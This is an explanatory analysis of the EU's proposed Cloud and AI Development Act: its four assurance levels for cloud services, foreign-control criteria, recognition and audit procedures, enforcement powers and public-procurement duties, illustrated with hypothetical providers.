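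CISPE has a commercial interest in how the badges are defined. The committee that wrote them consists of 14 European companies, many of which sell services that could earn a badge. One of them, Clever Cloud, belongs to a group that won a contract under the framework CISPE had criticised. The American providers have no vote. TechRadar's *AWS quits CISPE board as cloud group continues European push* reports that AWS left the board after a rule change but remained a member, and that Microsoft had joined. The rules make it harder for the hyperscalers to weaken the Sovereign badge, but they also let companies that would gain from excluding the hyperscalers design it.

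### The Gaia-X labels

Gaia-X, an industry association that grew out of a Franco-German project, has a graded system that predates the Commission's. At Level 1, a provider declares that it follows European data protection rules. Level 2 adds an independent check of cybersecurity and the option of keeping data in the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. At Level 3, according to Gaia-X's *Compliance Document Marketing Summary 2024* (2024), the provider must process the data only in the EEA and have its headquarters and main establishments there.

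Gaia-X also serves its members, which have included American hyperscalers as well as European companies. A system with several levels suits such a broad membership because most providers can earn at least one of them. But a buyer who knows only that a service has a Gaia-X label, and not which level, learns little about its protection from foreign law, since the location of the provider's headquarters matters only at Level 3.

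CISPE called Level 3 Europe's existing "organic" standard and based its Sovereign badge on it. The first five companies to reach that level included OVHcloud and the Italian provider Opiquad, according to Daily Squib's *Gaia-X enters season two of data spaces and digital ecosystems*. Opiquad also sits on the CISPE committee that wrote the badges.

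## What would the four assurance levels in the proposed Act require?

Level 1 in the proposed Act would mainly require providers to keep data and equipment in the EU. Level 2 would add safeguards against foreign governments and parent companies. Level 3 would generally exclude providers under non-EU control, and level 4 would also exclude software developed under non-EU control. An American-owned service could therefore reach level 1 and perhaps level 2. It could reach level 3 only if the Commission approved the United States as a trusted country, and it could not reach level 4.

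Article 16 creates the levels and leaves the details to two annexes. In the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), Annex II lists the criteria and Annex III lists the evidence that auditors should request. Unlike the framework the Commission used for its own purchases, the Act has no weighted score. A service must meet every criterion of its level and of the levels below, so failing one level 2 criterion also rules out levels 3 and 4.

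### The criteria at each level

In this table, "foreign" means from outside the EU, and the buyer is the public body that uses the service.

| Subject | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | In the EU, unless the buyer requires otherwise | In the EU | In the EU | In the EU |
| Customer data | In the EU, unless the buyer requires otherwise | As level 1 | As level 1 | No exception for sensitive data |
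| Staff | No general rule | In the EU; EU citizens if the buyer requires it | In the EU, and EU citizens | As level 3 |
| Technical support | Outsourcing outside the EU allowed, with safeguards | Only from within the EU | Only from within the EU, by EU residents and firms free of foreign control | As level 3 |
| Control of the provider | Foreign control allowed | Foreign control allowed, with safeguards | No foreign control, except from an approved country | No foreign control |
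| Subcontractors | Provider must disclose and supervise them | Established in the EU, with the same safeguards | Those that may need sensitive information must also be free of foreign control, with the same exception | As level 3, without the exception |
| Software supply chain | No specific rule | Full list of components, no remote tampering, code audits of foreign security components | As level 2 | No foreign control over the software's development |
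| Continuity | Foreign support must not weaken the provider's autonomy | Plan for replacing foreign software; foreign owners must be unable to disrupt the service | As level 2 | Plan for replacing foreign software |
| Training AI on service data | No rule | Not for AI systems that foreign states or companies operate | As level 2 | As level 2 |
| Cybersecurity | State-of-the-art standards | "Substantial" EU certificate, or a substitute | As level 2 | "High" EU certificate, or a substitute |

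Level 1 would require providers to keep a customer's files in the EU, along with metadata and telemetry, the records of who uses a service and how it performs. But it has no criterion on foreign governments' access to data, so it wouldn't protect a city tax office's files from an American warrant. Providers would assess themselves at level 1, while levels 2 to 4 would require an independent audit.

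Even at level 1, a foreign-controlled provider would have to guarantee that its home country doesn't require it to report software flaws to the authorities before attackers are known to have exploited them. A government that learned of a flaw early could use it to break into systems. China's 2021 rules give companies 48 hours to report newly discovered flaws, so a Chinese-controlled provider would probably fail this requirement.

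Law firms' summaries don't always match the annex. For example, Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* (2026) lists EU-based infrastructure as an addition at level 2, although it is already a level 1 criterion. The location rule that level 2 adds is about staff.

Level 3 requires a service's personnel to be EU citizens, while level 2 requires this only if the buyer insists on it. A separate criterion on technical support requires only that support staff live in the EU, but the European Commission counts them among a service's personnel, so the level 3 citizenship rule seems to apply to them too.

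The subcontractor rules cover only companies that have a direct contract with the provider and help deliver the service, so a subcontractor's own suppliers mostly fall outside them. At levels 3 and 4, the definition narrows to companies that may need classified or sensitive information. A company that only rented out the data-centre building and never saw such information could apparently be American-owned even on a level 4 service, although the level 2 rules would still apply to it. A separate criterion on technical support excludes foreign-controlled support and maintenance firms from level 3 upwards.

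The cybersecurity criterion depends on EUCS, the unfinished EU certificate. Until EUCS is finished, national certification schemes apply where they exist, and elsewhere providers must show that they meet the highest standards under EU law. The annexes don't explain how national schemes correspond to the EUCS grades "substantial" and "high". If a provider established in France needed SecNumCloud, that scheme's ownership caps would exclude an American-owned company that level 2 would accept. Annex III also lists a certificate based on a European technical specification with the same three grades as EUCS, which may avoid this problem.

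The Commission would have to review both annexes, including these criteria, at least every 18 months. It could amend them by delegated act unless the Parliament or the Council objected within two months. It could probably use a delegated act to update the list of acceptable certificates. Using one to remove the ban on foreign control at level 4 would be harder to defend, because EU law reserves the essential elements of a policy for the legislature.

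### When is a provider under foreign control?

The Act takes its definition of control from the regulation on the European Defence Fund, which finances joint military research. That regulation defines control as the ability to exercise decisive influence over a company, directly or through other companies. Unlike SecNumCloud, the Act sets no maximum foreign shareholding.

Auditors would trace a provider's shares to their ultimate owners and examine anyone with at least 5% of the capital or votes. They would also check who appoints the board, what majority each important decision needs and who can block it. An American fund with 30% of the shares and no special rights would probably not control a provider if a German family owned the other 70%. But a fund with 20% might control a provider whose statutes required 85% of the votes to approve its strategy. Neither provider would qualify for SecNumCloud,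 because the first fund's shareholding is too large and the second fund has a veto.

Control can also come from contracts or debt. The European Commission's example is a very important long-term supply agreement combined with structural links between the companies. A lender could also have control if the provider depended on it so heavily that the lender could obtain concessions on strategy. Auditors would have to judge whether such a relationship gives an outsider about as much power as owning shares would.

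This is a better test of foreign influence than a fixed cap, but less predictable. A provider can check for itself whether a shareholder has more than 24%, but it can't be as sure how an auditor will interpret a loan, a licence and a board seat taken together.

Annex II may also have a gap, because it refers to control by a third country or by a legal entity established in one, but not to control by an individual. Read literally, it wouldn't cover an American who personally owned a French provider. Auditors are supposed to identify the ultimate owners, which suggests that the Commission didn't intend to leave individuals out.

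European-owned providers can also come under foreign law through their business abroad. From level 2 upwards, a provider with a subsidiary outside the EU must keep it legally, technically and organisationally separate. The subsidiary can't have access to European customers' data, and it must pass any foreign government's request to the European company for legal assessment. This would help if police approached the subsidiary, but less if a court ordered the European parent itself to produce data, as in OVHcloud's Canadian case. The separation rule also doesn't cover a European company that sells directly to American customers and has no US subsidiary.

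### What must a foreign-owned provider prove at level 2?

A foreign-controlled provider can qualify for level 2 if its legal, technical and organisational safeguards achieve four results:

- Its owner can't use its control to restrict the provider's ability to deliver the service.
- Foreign states and companies can't obtain customers' data.
- They can't interrupt the service or reduce its quality.
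- The owner can't make the provider apply foreign sanctions or embargoes, unless these are legitimate under EU or national law.

The second and third are especially demanding because the provider must prevent foreign access and disruption, not merely make them less likely. The European Commission suggests in Annex III that auditors look for proof that the provider is "unable to comply, legally, technically and operationally" with a foreign request. The provider should also show that it will tell the customer about each request and confirm that it refused.

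An American-owned company would struggle to prove this. Under the CLOUD Act, its parent may have to produce data that the subsidiary holds, and American secrecy orders could stop it from telling the customer. Encryption could keep some data unreadable, but the company would also need to resist orders to cut off a customer. If the United States sanctioned a European official, as it did Karim Khan, the subsidiary would have to keep the official's account open without help from its parent.

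A strict auditor might conclude that no wholly American-owned company can meet these criteria. The safeguards would then do little for the companies that dominate Europe's market, though they would still matter for providers from countries whose governments have narrower powers. A more lenient auditor might accept separate management, EU-based staff and strong technical barriers. Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, describes level 2 as open to foreign-controlled providers that take such measures.

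It is unclear whether the hyperscalers' European subsidiaries could go beyond level 1, and this is probably the most important ambiguity in the four levels. Recital 48, part of the preamble, favours the strict reading, under which they could not. In it, the European Commission writes that the tailored versions of services that providers have launched in response to sovereignty concerns don't solve the problems of foreign law and disruption. A recital can help a court interpret the criteria, but it can't add a ban on American ownership that they don't contain.

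At level 3 only, Annex II requires a Commission decision approving the home country of a foreign-controlled provider. Annex III suggests that auditors ask any foreign-controlled provider for this decision, without limiting the check to level 3. Annex II's narrower rule should prevail, since Annex III is labelled indicative. Both annexes also cite Article 19 for these decisions, although the power is in Article 18, so the inconsistency may be due to careless drafting.

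### Who controls the software at level 4?

Level 4 combines the ban on foreign control of the provider with a similar test for its software, rather than banning foreign interference in general. No foreign state or company may have effective control over how that software is designed, developed and maintained. The European Commission defines effective control broadly, to include the power to materially influence future versions, maintenance priorities, security fixes and long-term support.

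At levels 2 and 3, a European provider could license an American database if it audited the security-relevant code, blocked any feature that would let someone disrupt the system remotely, and had a plan for replacing the database. At level 4, the provider would fail even if it took these precautions and inspected all the code, because the American company would still decide what to develop next and which flaws to fix first.

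Open-source software is harder to classify, because foreign companies or foundations often coordinate its development. Most cloud services use the Linux operating system, for example, and in October 2024 the developers of its kernel, or core, removed about a dozen Russians from the list of maintainers to comply with legal requirements. After a dispute, a European provider could continue with its own copy of Linux, but it would have to maintain the code or find others to do so.

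One level 4 criterion bans foreign effective control over software components, while another requires only that providers using open-source software prevent remote tampering. If both apply to such software, a provider may have to show that no foreign organisation controls any open-source program it depends on, or maintain its own version. If only the second applies, level 4 is much easier to reach. Annex III suggests warning customers when open-source software comes under foreign control, so foreign control alone may not disqualify a service. But the suggestion also covers levels 2 and 3, so it doesn't settle whether level 4 allows such control.

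No level restricts the origin of computer hardware, because Annex II excludes hardware from its criteria. Servers must be in the EU, but they can contain American chips. The Act therefore avoids the problem that makes SEAL-4 unattainable in the Commission's purchasing framework.

### Which foreign countries could qualify for level 3?

Article 18 would let the Commission approve a third country so that providers under its control could apply for level 3. A committee of national officials would vote on each approval. The Commission would have to change, suspend or repeal the approval if the country stopped meeting the conditions.

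A foreign-controlled provider needs no approval at levels 1 and 2, although WSGR Data Advisor, a blog by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, presents approval as the way for non-EU providers to win public contracts. Approval removes only the ban on foreign control. An approved British-owned provider would still need a company, servers and staff in the EU, and would have to prove the same four results as at level 2. Its British engineers couldn't work on the service unless they were also EU citizens.

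A country must meet six conditions. The first is a relevant data-protection adequacy decision, which is the European Commission's finding that the country protects personal data well enough for European companies to send it there. Britain and Japan have decisions that don't require individual companies to sign up. The American decision covers only companies that have joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, and according to WSGR Data Advisor, it is unclear whether that would be enough. In recital 61, the Commission says it should check whether a decision covers the whole country or only certified organisations, but it doesn't say a partial decision is insufficient. If the Court of Justice annulled the framework, the United States would fail this condition.

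The condition is an odd fit for level 3, where data normally stays in the EU anyway. It makes more sense as an indication that a country's legal system respects privacy, but it does little to show whether that country could shut down a service.

The second condition is that no foreign government can have powers over a provider to access non-personal data in ways that conflict with the Data Act. Under that law, a foreign order can be enforceable if it is based on an international agreement. Without one, the foreign legal system must require orders to be specific, reasoned and proportionate, and must let the provider challenge them before a court that can consider European interests.

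A CLOUD Act warrant might satisfy these rules, because it names a particular crime and the provider can object in court. Section 702 is harder to reconcile with them because judges do not approve individual targets. It has lapsed, but Congress may renew it. The Commission would also have to examine Britain's Investigatory Powers Act, which lets ministers require companies to assist with surveillance, and Japan's 2025 law on monitoring some communications data to detect cyberattacks. Neither law alone determines the outcome, which also depends on the details of court review and the types of data involved.

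The third condition is that the country has no measures that could force the provider to disrupt its service or apply sanctions, unless those sanctions are legitimate under EU or national law. This seems to cover any such power a country has, whether or not it uses it. The United States, Britain and Japan can all impose sanctions on foreigners, so all three would have difficulty qualifying if having the power is enough to fail.

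The exception for legitimate sanctions could make the test less severe. A British ban on serving a Russian bank that the EU had also sanctioned would cause no problem. American sanctions against officials of the International Criminal Court have no EU equivalent, so they are much harder to fit into the exception. The Act doesn't explain how the Commission should treat a country whose sanctions match the EU's now but could diverge at any time.

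The fourth condition rules out measures that impede the provider's supply of state-of-the-art technologies and services. This appears to cover export controls. In January 2025 the American government issued a rule that would have limited exports of advanced AI chips to some EU members, including Poland, but withdrew it in May before it took effect. Britain and Japan also have export controls. As with sanctions, it is unclear whether the Commission should count only measures that affect Europe now or also the power to introduce new ones.

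The last two conditions, which concern trade, require the country to keep its market open to European cloud services and give them access to public contracts equivalent to what its own companies receive in the EU. The United States, Britain and Japan belong to the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, but each has its own exceptions. The Commission would need to compare access to cloud contracts specifically, including any special rules for defence and security.

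These trade conditions give the EU a bargaining tool, but they don't make a foreign-controlled service safer. A country could have excellent protection against surveillance and still fail them because it reserved government contracts for its own companies. The conditions therefore fit the Act's industrial aims better than its aim of protecting public order.

### When is an AI system a cloud service?

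The Act takes its definition of a cloud service from NIS2. That definition covers digital services that give customers remote, on-demand access to a pool of shared computing resources that can grow or shrink with demand. In recital 10, the European Commission includes remote access to a hosted AI system, but not the system itself or its model. The definition in Article 2 doesn't mention AI.

How the levels apply to AI depends on how a ministry obtains it. If the ministry uses a chatbot hosted on an American developer's servers in the United States, the developer is the cloud provider and would fail level 1 because of the servers' location. If a European provider instead licensed the same model and ran it in its own data centre, auditors would examine that provider, its staff and its equipment, and the model's American origin wouldn't by itself count against the service. A ministry that ran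 the model only on its own computer probably wouldn't be buying a cloud service.

The model's place in the software supply chain is still unclear. The annexes cover software, which EU law defines as computer code. An AI model is mainly a very large set of numbers, which separate code uses to produce an answer. That code would have to meet the software criteria, but recital 10 suggests that the model would not. A level 4 chatbot could therefore run an American model. The developer couldn't switch off the ministry's copy remotely, but the ministry might depend on the developer for the next version.

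From level 2 upwards, the proposed Act would bar anyone from using the data generated by a service, including a ministry's questions, to train or fine-tune an AI system operated by a foreign state or by a company established outside the EU. Auditors could ask for contracts, data-flow diagrams and records of what each piece of data was used for.

The wording has two problems. First, an Irish subsidiary of an American AI company is established in the EU, so the ban might not cover an AI system that the subsidiary operates itself. Annex III suggests that auditors look for a promise to use the data only to deliver the service, which would close much of this gap, but the promise is not a criterion. Second, the criterion forbids transfers of this data outside the EU "in any case", but another rule at levels 2 and 3 lets the buyer permit transfers of customer data, including telemetry.

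### How would four typical offers fare?

No service has gone through the Act's procedure, so these results are for hypothetical providers. Each provider meets the ordinary security and location rules unless the table lists a problem.

| Offer | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary European region of a US hyperscaler | Possible, if telemetry stays in the EU | Unlikely | No | No |
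| Separate EU company owned by a US group | Yes | Open | Only if the Commission approves the United States | No |
| EU-controlled venture running licensed US software | Yes | Likely | Possible, depending on the licence | Almost certainly not |
| EU-owned provider using foreign chips | Yes | Likely | Likely | Open |

An ordinary hyperscaler region may keep the customer's files in Frankfurt but share login, billing or monitoring systems with other continents. If those systems send metadata to the United States, the service fails level 1 unless the buyer has explicitly required that transfer. Level 1 allows support staff outside the EU under certain conditions, but level 2 does not. Even if the United States were approved, the region could not reach level 3 without separate EU-based operations.

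The separate EU company, which might resemble AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, avoids those location problems. Whether it reaches level 2 depends on how strictly the auditor interprets the duty to prevent foreign access and disruption. The company would also need a tested plan for replacing its parent's software. The European Commission accepts an alternative with basic functions if no equivalent exists, but even that could be a large project for a service built entirely on the parent's technology.

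A European-controlled venture such as S3NS has a better chance at level 3. Under a note in Annex III, joint ventures between European and foreign companies can qualify for "this level". The note doesn't name the level, but the list above it mentions only level 3, where providers should show that their foreign software licences contain no unjustified restrictions. The auditor could still find foreign control if the American partner can block strategic decisions. A licence alone probably wouldn't give the partner control, but a long and important one might if the partner also had shares or board seats. The venture would fail level 4 because the American company controls the software's development. SecNumCloud, the French qualification, has no equivalent test, so a service could hold it and still fail level 4.

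The fourth provider is European-owned and uses Nvidia chips for AI work. The chips themselves don't count against it because the test excludes hardware, but they need firmware and drivers, the programs that make the hardware work and let other software use it. Nvidia controls much of the development of these programs. Annex II doesn't define the boundary between hardware and software, so the result depends on how auditors classify them. The provider fails level 4 if auditors treat them as software components, but it could pass if they treat them as part of the chip and the rest of its software meets the test.

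## How would a cloud service be recognised, audited and supervised?

A provider would apply to the authority in its home country for recognition. The authority would check the evidence and then give other member states 60 days to object. The provider would assess itself for level 1 and hire an independent auditor for levels 2 to 4. Recognition would hold throughout the EU and have no expiry date, although an auditor would review services at levels 2 to 4 every year. National authorities could inspect providers, fine them and revoke recognition, but the European Commission has not proposed a power to suspend recognition during an investigation.

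Providers don't need recognition to run a cloud business in Europe, but the law firm Simmons & Simmons notes that it may matter commercially where public customers require a particular level.

### Self-assessment at level 1

Suppose a Dutch company wants to sell online storage to public bodies. For level 1, it compares its service with the criteria and signs an EU statement of conformity, which makes it responsible for the service's compliance. It must publish the statement and send it, with the evidence, to the Dutch authority, which then decides whether to recognise the service.

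Small and medium-sized providers skip that decision, and their statements count automatically in every member state. Under the EU's usual definition, these providers have fewer than 250 employees and either a turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. The exemption spares these firms some paperwork, but a public body could rely on a claim that nobody outside the company has checked.

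The Act also doesn't explain who would enter services covered by the exemption in the public list of recognised services. The authority that recognised a service has to enter it, but no authority takes a decision on a small provider's statement.

Level 1 statements never come up for renewal. A provider must report important changes, but the yearly review applies only to audited services.

### What the auditor can inspect

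Larch later applies for level 3 because it wants to host case files for a public prosecutor. It chooses an auditing organisation and pays for the audit. It must give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises and answer their questions. They can also interview staff, test systems and consult outside sources.

The European Commission lists the evidence that auditors should request. To confirm that Larch operates in the EU, they could ask for leases, utility bills, payroll records and timesheets. They would want the street address of every site, including those that hold backups, and could check the equipment against invoices and delivery notes. Network diagrams and access logs would help them check whether data leaves the EU and whether anyone outside it can log in as an administrator. Because level 3 requires EU citizens, they could also check passports or identity cards.

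Software is harder to check. Larch must list all its components, including open-source ones, and provide test reports showing that nobody can use a remote feature to tamper with the service. If it uses an American company's database, it must also get permission for the auditors to read the source code. S3NS got access to Google's code, but a company of Larch's size might have less success with a large supplier.

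The auditors must judge whether the evidence is relevant, sufficient and reliable, and then give a positive or negative opinion. A negative opinion comes with recommendations and a suggested timetable for meeting them. If the auditors couldn't check something, they must explain why in their report. The articles don't say whether the opinion can still be positive in that case. Recital 56 reserves a positive opinion for services where "all evidence shows" compliance, which suggests that it can't but doesn't fully resolve the question.

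### From application to recognition

Larch sends the Dutch authority the audit report, the positive opinion and all the evidence the auditors received. The authority can ask other countries' authorities to help evaluate it.

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Another authority accepts or refuses a request to help | 15 days |
| The home authority assesses the evidence | 60 days after it accepts the application |
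| The provider supplies missing information | The 60-day clock stops, normally for no more than 30 days in total |
| The provider comments on a planned rejection | 30 days |
| Other authorities review a draft recognition | 60 days |
| The home authority responds to an objection | 15 days after the review period, or after an objection that follows a request for clarification |
| The Commission settles a dispute | No deadline |

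Larch could be recognised about four months after the Dutch authority accepts its application, if nobody objects or asks for clarification. The audit comes before those four months, and the authority has no deadline for accepting an application.

Suppose the French authority objects that Larch doesn't meet level 3. The Dutch authority can withdraw its draft or stand by it. If the Dutch authority stands by its draft, the French authority can refer the case to the Commission, whose decision binds both. Larch has to wait for that decision, however long it takes.

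Once the Dutch authority has recognised the service, it enters it in a public repository that the Commission maintains. A buyer in Portugal could look up Larch there without examining the audit evidence. If Larch later lost its recognition, a record of the loss would stay public for five years.

Four months is much shorter than the two to three years SecNumCloud usually takes, but the SecNumCloud period includes the assessment itself, and ANSSI is involved from the start. Under the Act, the authority may not see the service until the audit has ended. With 60 days to review the evidence, it would have to rely heavily on the auditors' work.

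A SecNumCloud qualification also expires after three years, whereas recognition under the Act would continue until an authority changed or revoked it. Each year, Larch would have to submit its audit report for review by the same or different auditors. They would check the service against the current criteria and could confirm, update or revoke the opinion. If the Commission had tightened the criteria, Larch would have to meet the new ones.

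The Act would start to apply a year after it enters into force, which is also the deadline for member states to name their authorities. On that day, the only recognised services would probably be those of small providers at level 1.

### A foreign company buys a level 3 provider

Two years later, an American company agrees to buy 60% of Larch. In this example the Commission hasn't approved the United States, so providers under American control can't qualify for level 3.

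Larch must tell its auditors and the Dutch authority "as soon as possible" after learning of anything that may affect its recognition. The wording is broad enough to cover signing the sale agreement, but Larch might argue that nothing has changed until the buyer owns the shares. Unlike SecNumCloud, the Act doesn't generally require a provider to tell its customers about a change of ownership, so the prosecutor might first learn of the sale from the press.

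The auditors reassess Larch first. A 60% shareholder would normally control the company, so they should withdraw their positive opinion for level 3 and inform the Dutch authority. The authority then reviews the recognition and, if it changes or revokes it, must notify the other national authorities and the Commission. The authority can't use the Act to stop the sale, but national law on foreign investment might allow the government to do so.

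Larch might try to keep level 2, which allows foreign control with safeguards. The original audit probably didn't test those safeguards, because Larch had no foreign owner at the time, so the auditors would need new evidence. The Act lets the authority amend a recognition. Other countries could object to the original decision, but the Act doesn't specify whether they could also object to a move from level 3 to level 2.

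None of these steps has a fixed deadline. Larch would keep its level 3 recognition until the Dutch authority acted, even if the American company already controlled it. If Larch didn't report the sale, it might go unnoticed for several months, until the next yearly review. Another country's authority, or the Commission, could ask the Dutch authority to investigate, and it would normally have two months to reply.

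### What happens to existing contracts?

No article ends a contract when a service loses its recognition. Under Article 30, bodies such as the prosecutor's office may "only procure" services at the level they need. The prosecutor could argue that it met this duty when it signed and may therefore keep using Larch until the contract ends. But in the explanatory memorandum, the European Commission describes a duty to "procure and use" such services, which would make it hard for the prosecutor to keep using Larch.

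The Act gives public bodies up to 12 months to move to another service, but only when a government's risk assessment requires the move. Losing recognition doesn't start the 12 months by itself. The Dutch government could carry out a new assessment after the sale, since it may do so whenever necessary.

The prosecutor would be safer with a clause like SecNumCloud's that let it leave without penalty if Larch lost level 3. The EU's Data Act already lets cloud customers switch provider with at most two months' notice, but it doesn't abolish penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early.

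### What national authorities could do

The European Commission lists the authorities' powers in Article 26. They can use several of them directly or by asking a court.

| Power | What the authority could do | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Information requests | Require information from a provider, its auditors or another business that may reasonably have it | To investigate a suspected infringement |
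| Inspections | Inspect business premises, and examine, seize or copy information in any form | To investigate a suspected infringement |
| Questions to staff | Ask employees or representatives for explanations and record the answers if they consent | To investigate a suspected infringement |
| Orders | Order a provider to end an infringement and impose proportionate remedies | To end the infringement |
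| Fines | Fine those who break the rules or disobey an investigative order | To punish a failure to comply |
| Periodic penalty payments | Charge repeated amounts until the failure ends | To enforce an order to end an infringement, or an investigative order |
| Suspension | None | None |

The authority's lack of a power to suspend matters most in a case like Larch's. If the authority suspected a secret takeover, it could inspect the company's offices and seize documents, but it couldn't provisionally remove the service from level 3. The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, gives national authorities a very similar list of powers and adds interim measures to prevent serious harm. The legislature could add such measures here too.

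Authorities may use these powers only where they need them for their recognition tasks under Article 17. Those tasks clearly include investigating a provider that misled the authority to obtain recognition. The duty to report changes is in Article 23, so a provider might challenge an inspection that concerned only an unreported sale. The challenge would probably fail, because the authority has to decide whether its recognition still stands and, under Article 28, should investigate when another country raises a suspicion.

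The limit is a bigger problem with small providers at level 1. The authority does not decide whether to recognise their statements, so its power to investigate a false statement is less certain.

### Penalties and compensation

Each member state would set its own penalties for providers, which would have to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", but the Act sets no minimum or maximum amount. Authorities would consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, whether the provider tried to repair the damage, what it gained and whether it had broken the rules before. They would also consider its annual turnover in the EU.

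The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. Under the Act, one country could set a similar percentage while another set a low fixed sum. For a provider with large public contracts, a low fine might cost less than admitting that it no longer qualified.

Customers could also claim compensation for losses that a provider caused by breaking its obligations. If Larch hid the sale and the prosecutor had to move its files in a hurry, the prosecutor could claim the extra cost. The claim would be much weaker if Larch reported the sale promptly, because selling a company isn't an infringement. The prosecutor would then probably have to pay for its own move unless the contract said otherwise.

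### Auditors who depend on their clients

A provider that chooses and pays its auditor can favour one that asks few questions. The Act forbids fees that depend on the result. Auditors can't have sold the provider other services related to the subject of the audit in the preceding 12 months, and they must promise not to sell any for the following 12. They need proven expertise in auditing cloud services, but no public body has to approve or accredit them. ANSSI, by contrast, authorises the assessors for SecNumCloud.

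The rule on changing auditors is probably a drafting mistake. An organisation may not audit a provider if it has audited that provider or a connected company under the Act in the previous ten years. Since each audit covers one service, a company with eight services might need eight different auditors. If yearly reviews counted as audits, the rule would also contradict the permission for the same auditors to carry them out. The corresponding rule in the Digital Services Act allows a provider to keep the same auditor for up to ten consecutive years, which may be what the Commission intended.

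Even under a stricter rotation rule, a provider could shop around for a favourable opinion. If Larch received a negative opinion, it could seek a positive one from another auditor and send only that to the Dutch authority. The Act doesn't expressly require it to disclose the failed audit. Under the Digital Services Act, large platforms must publish their audit reports, with confidential parts removed, and send the full reports to the regulators. A similar duty would let authorities compare opinions and would give auditors a reputation to protect.

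The Act penalises providers but contains no specific penalty for careless auditing, such as approving a service that plainly fails the criteria. An authority could, however, fine an auditor for ignoring a request for information. The Commission could reduce some of these weaknesses by using a delegated act to set detailed rules on audit methods and auditors' competence.

### Can a provider choose its home authority?

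A provider must deal with the authority in the country of its main establishment, where it runs its finances and operations, so a letterbox company wouldn't be enough. But a large group that creates a new company for its sovereign service can choose which country to base it in, and the choice could matter because authorities may disagree about whether an American-owned service can meet level 2.

The GDPR shows how relying on one country's supervisor can go wrong and how other countries can correct it. Ireland's privacy authority supervises many American technology companies because they have their European headquarters there, and other authorities have often accused it of being slow or lenient. It proposed fining WhatsApp €30 million to €50 million. After other authorities objected, the European Data Protection Board issued a binding decision, and the fine rose to €225 million in 2021.

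The Act has a comparable check when a service first applies, since any authority can object and take the dispute to the Commission. The check is much weaker afterwards. If France believed that a service recognised in Ireland no longer met the criteria, it could only ask the Irish authority to investigate. That authority would have to give reasons for its answer, but neither France nor the Commission could overrule it under the Act. The Commission could still sue Ireland for failing to apply EU law, which usually takes years. Letting the Commission also settle disputes over existing recognitions would close most of this gap.

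### Who would do the work?

National authorities would do most of the supervision. The Act requires member states to give them enough money, technical resources and staff, but sets no staffing level. A member state can assign the work to an existing body, such as its cybersecurity agency. France could use ANSSI's experience. A smaller country might have few specialists who can assess both a shareholder agreement and a network diagram.

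The European Commission estimates that it would itself need 25 full-time posts for the whole Act, including its data-centre and joint-purchasing measures. Existing staff would fill 15 of these posts, and 10 would be additional. The Commission's digital policy department would have 13 posts and its IT department 12. The same small group would have to review 27 countries' risk assessments, settle disputes over recognition, keep the criteria up to date and run the repository.

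That might not be enough at the start, when disputes probably won't be rare, because the first decision on an American-owned service at level 2 could set the pattern for all the others. The Commission plans to charge fees for joint purchasing and for administering shared public cloud capacity, but not for recognition, so more applications wouldn't bring in money for more staff.

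## Who would have to buy recognised cloud services?

Under the proposed Act, almost every public body in the EU that buys cloud services would have to choose recognised ones. Each government and EU institution would first decide which of its activities matter to public order. Those activities would need a service at level 2, 3 or 4, and all other public buying would need at least level 1. A public body could make an exception if no suitable service existed, if an earlier tender had failed or if the cost was disproportionate. Private companies would have no such duty at first, but the Commission could later impose assessments and protective measures on those in critical sectors.

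### How governments would assess their own activities

Article 29 of the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) requires member states and EU bodies to identify public activities that use or will use cloud services and that help preserve public order. These activities must be in a sector covered by NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, or in national security, internal security, external border management, defence, justice or law enforcement. The NIS2 sectors include energy, transport, health, drinking water, food and public administration.

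The government then chooses level 2, 3 or 4 for each activity. It must consider how sensitive and extensive the data is, and how public order would suffer if a foreign state or company obtained the data unlawfully or if the service stopped.

The Act doesn't define public order. In recital 50, the European Commission interprets the term broadly, and counts sanctions, espionage and even monopoly prices that harm public finances among the risks. A government that wanted a short list could instead cite recital 52, which says that most public services would not require the highest levels.

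The city tax office is a borderline case. NIS2 covers public administration, but its annex lists only central and regional bodies, and each country decides whether to add local ones. A government could leave the tax office at level 1, which doesn't protect its files from an American warrant. Or it could require level 2 or higher, arguing that tax collection is public administration whoever does it.

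The Commission would prescribe the assessment method. Governments would have to send it their results within three months and identify any departures from the method. If the Commission considered a level inappropriate, it could set a different one through an implementing act, unless a qualified majority of national officials voted against it. The Commission could therefore overrule a government's initial decision, although Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* reports that the assessment will remain within the competence of the member states.

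The Commission's power covers the level that a government has chosen for an activity, but it may not reach an activity that the government left off its list. For defence, governments would probably also object to the power on national-security grounds, as they have done with the supplier rules in the revision of the Cybersecurity Act.

### A tourism campaign, a hospital and a border database

No government has carried out an assessment yet, so the last column of this table is a prediction.

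| Activity | Fixed by the text | Left to the state | Likely level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tourism campaign | At least level 1 | Nothing | 1 |
| Public hospital's patient records | At least level 2, if the state finds that they matter to public order | Whether they matter to public order, and which level they need | 2 or 3 |
| Border database | At least level 2, once the state accepts that it matters to public order | Which level it needs | 3 or 4 |

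Suppose a national tourist board needs to host a campaign's website, videos and mailing list. Tourism is not one of the listed sectors or areas. Even if a ministry ran the campaign itself, and so counted as public administration, a leak of the mailing list wouldn't threaten public order. An American-owned provider could win the contract if it met the level 1 criteria.

The hospital's case is less clear. *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, by the law firm Eubelius, lists health as a sector that may be relevant to public order, but the state must also find that the particular activity helps to preserve public order. Patient records are sensitive, and losing access to them could force a hospital to cancel operations, so a government would struggle to justify leaving them out. It could still choose between level 2, which may admit American-owned providers, and level 3, which generally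 excludes them. France and Germany already disagree about who may host health data and might well choose differently. A private hospital would have no duty to buy recognised services, even if it used the same software for the same kind of patients.

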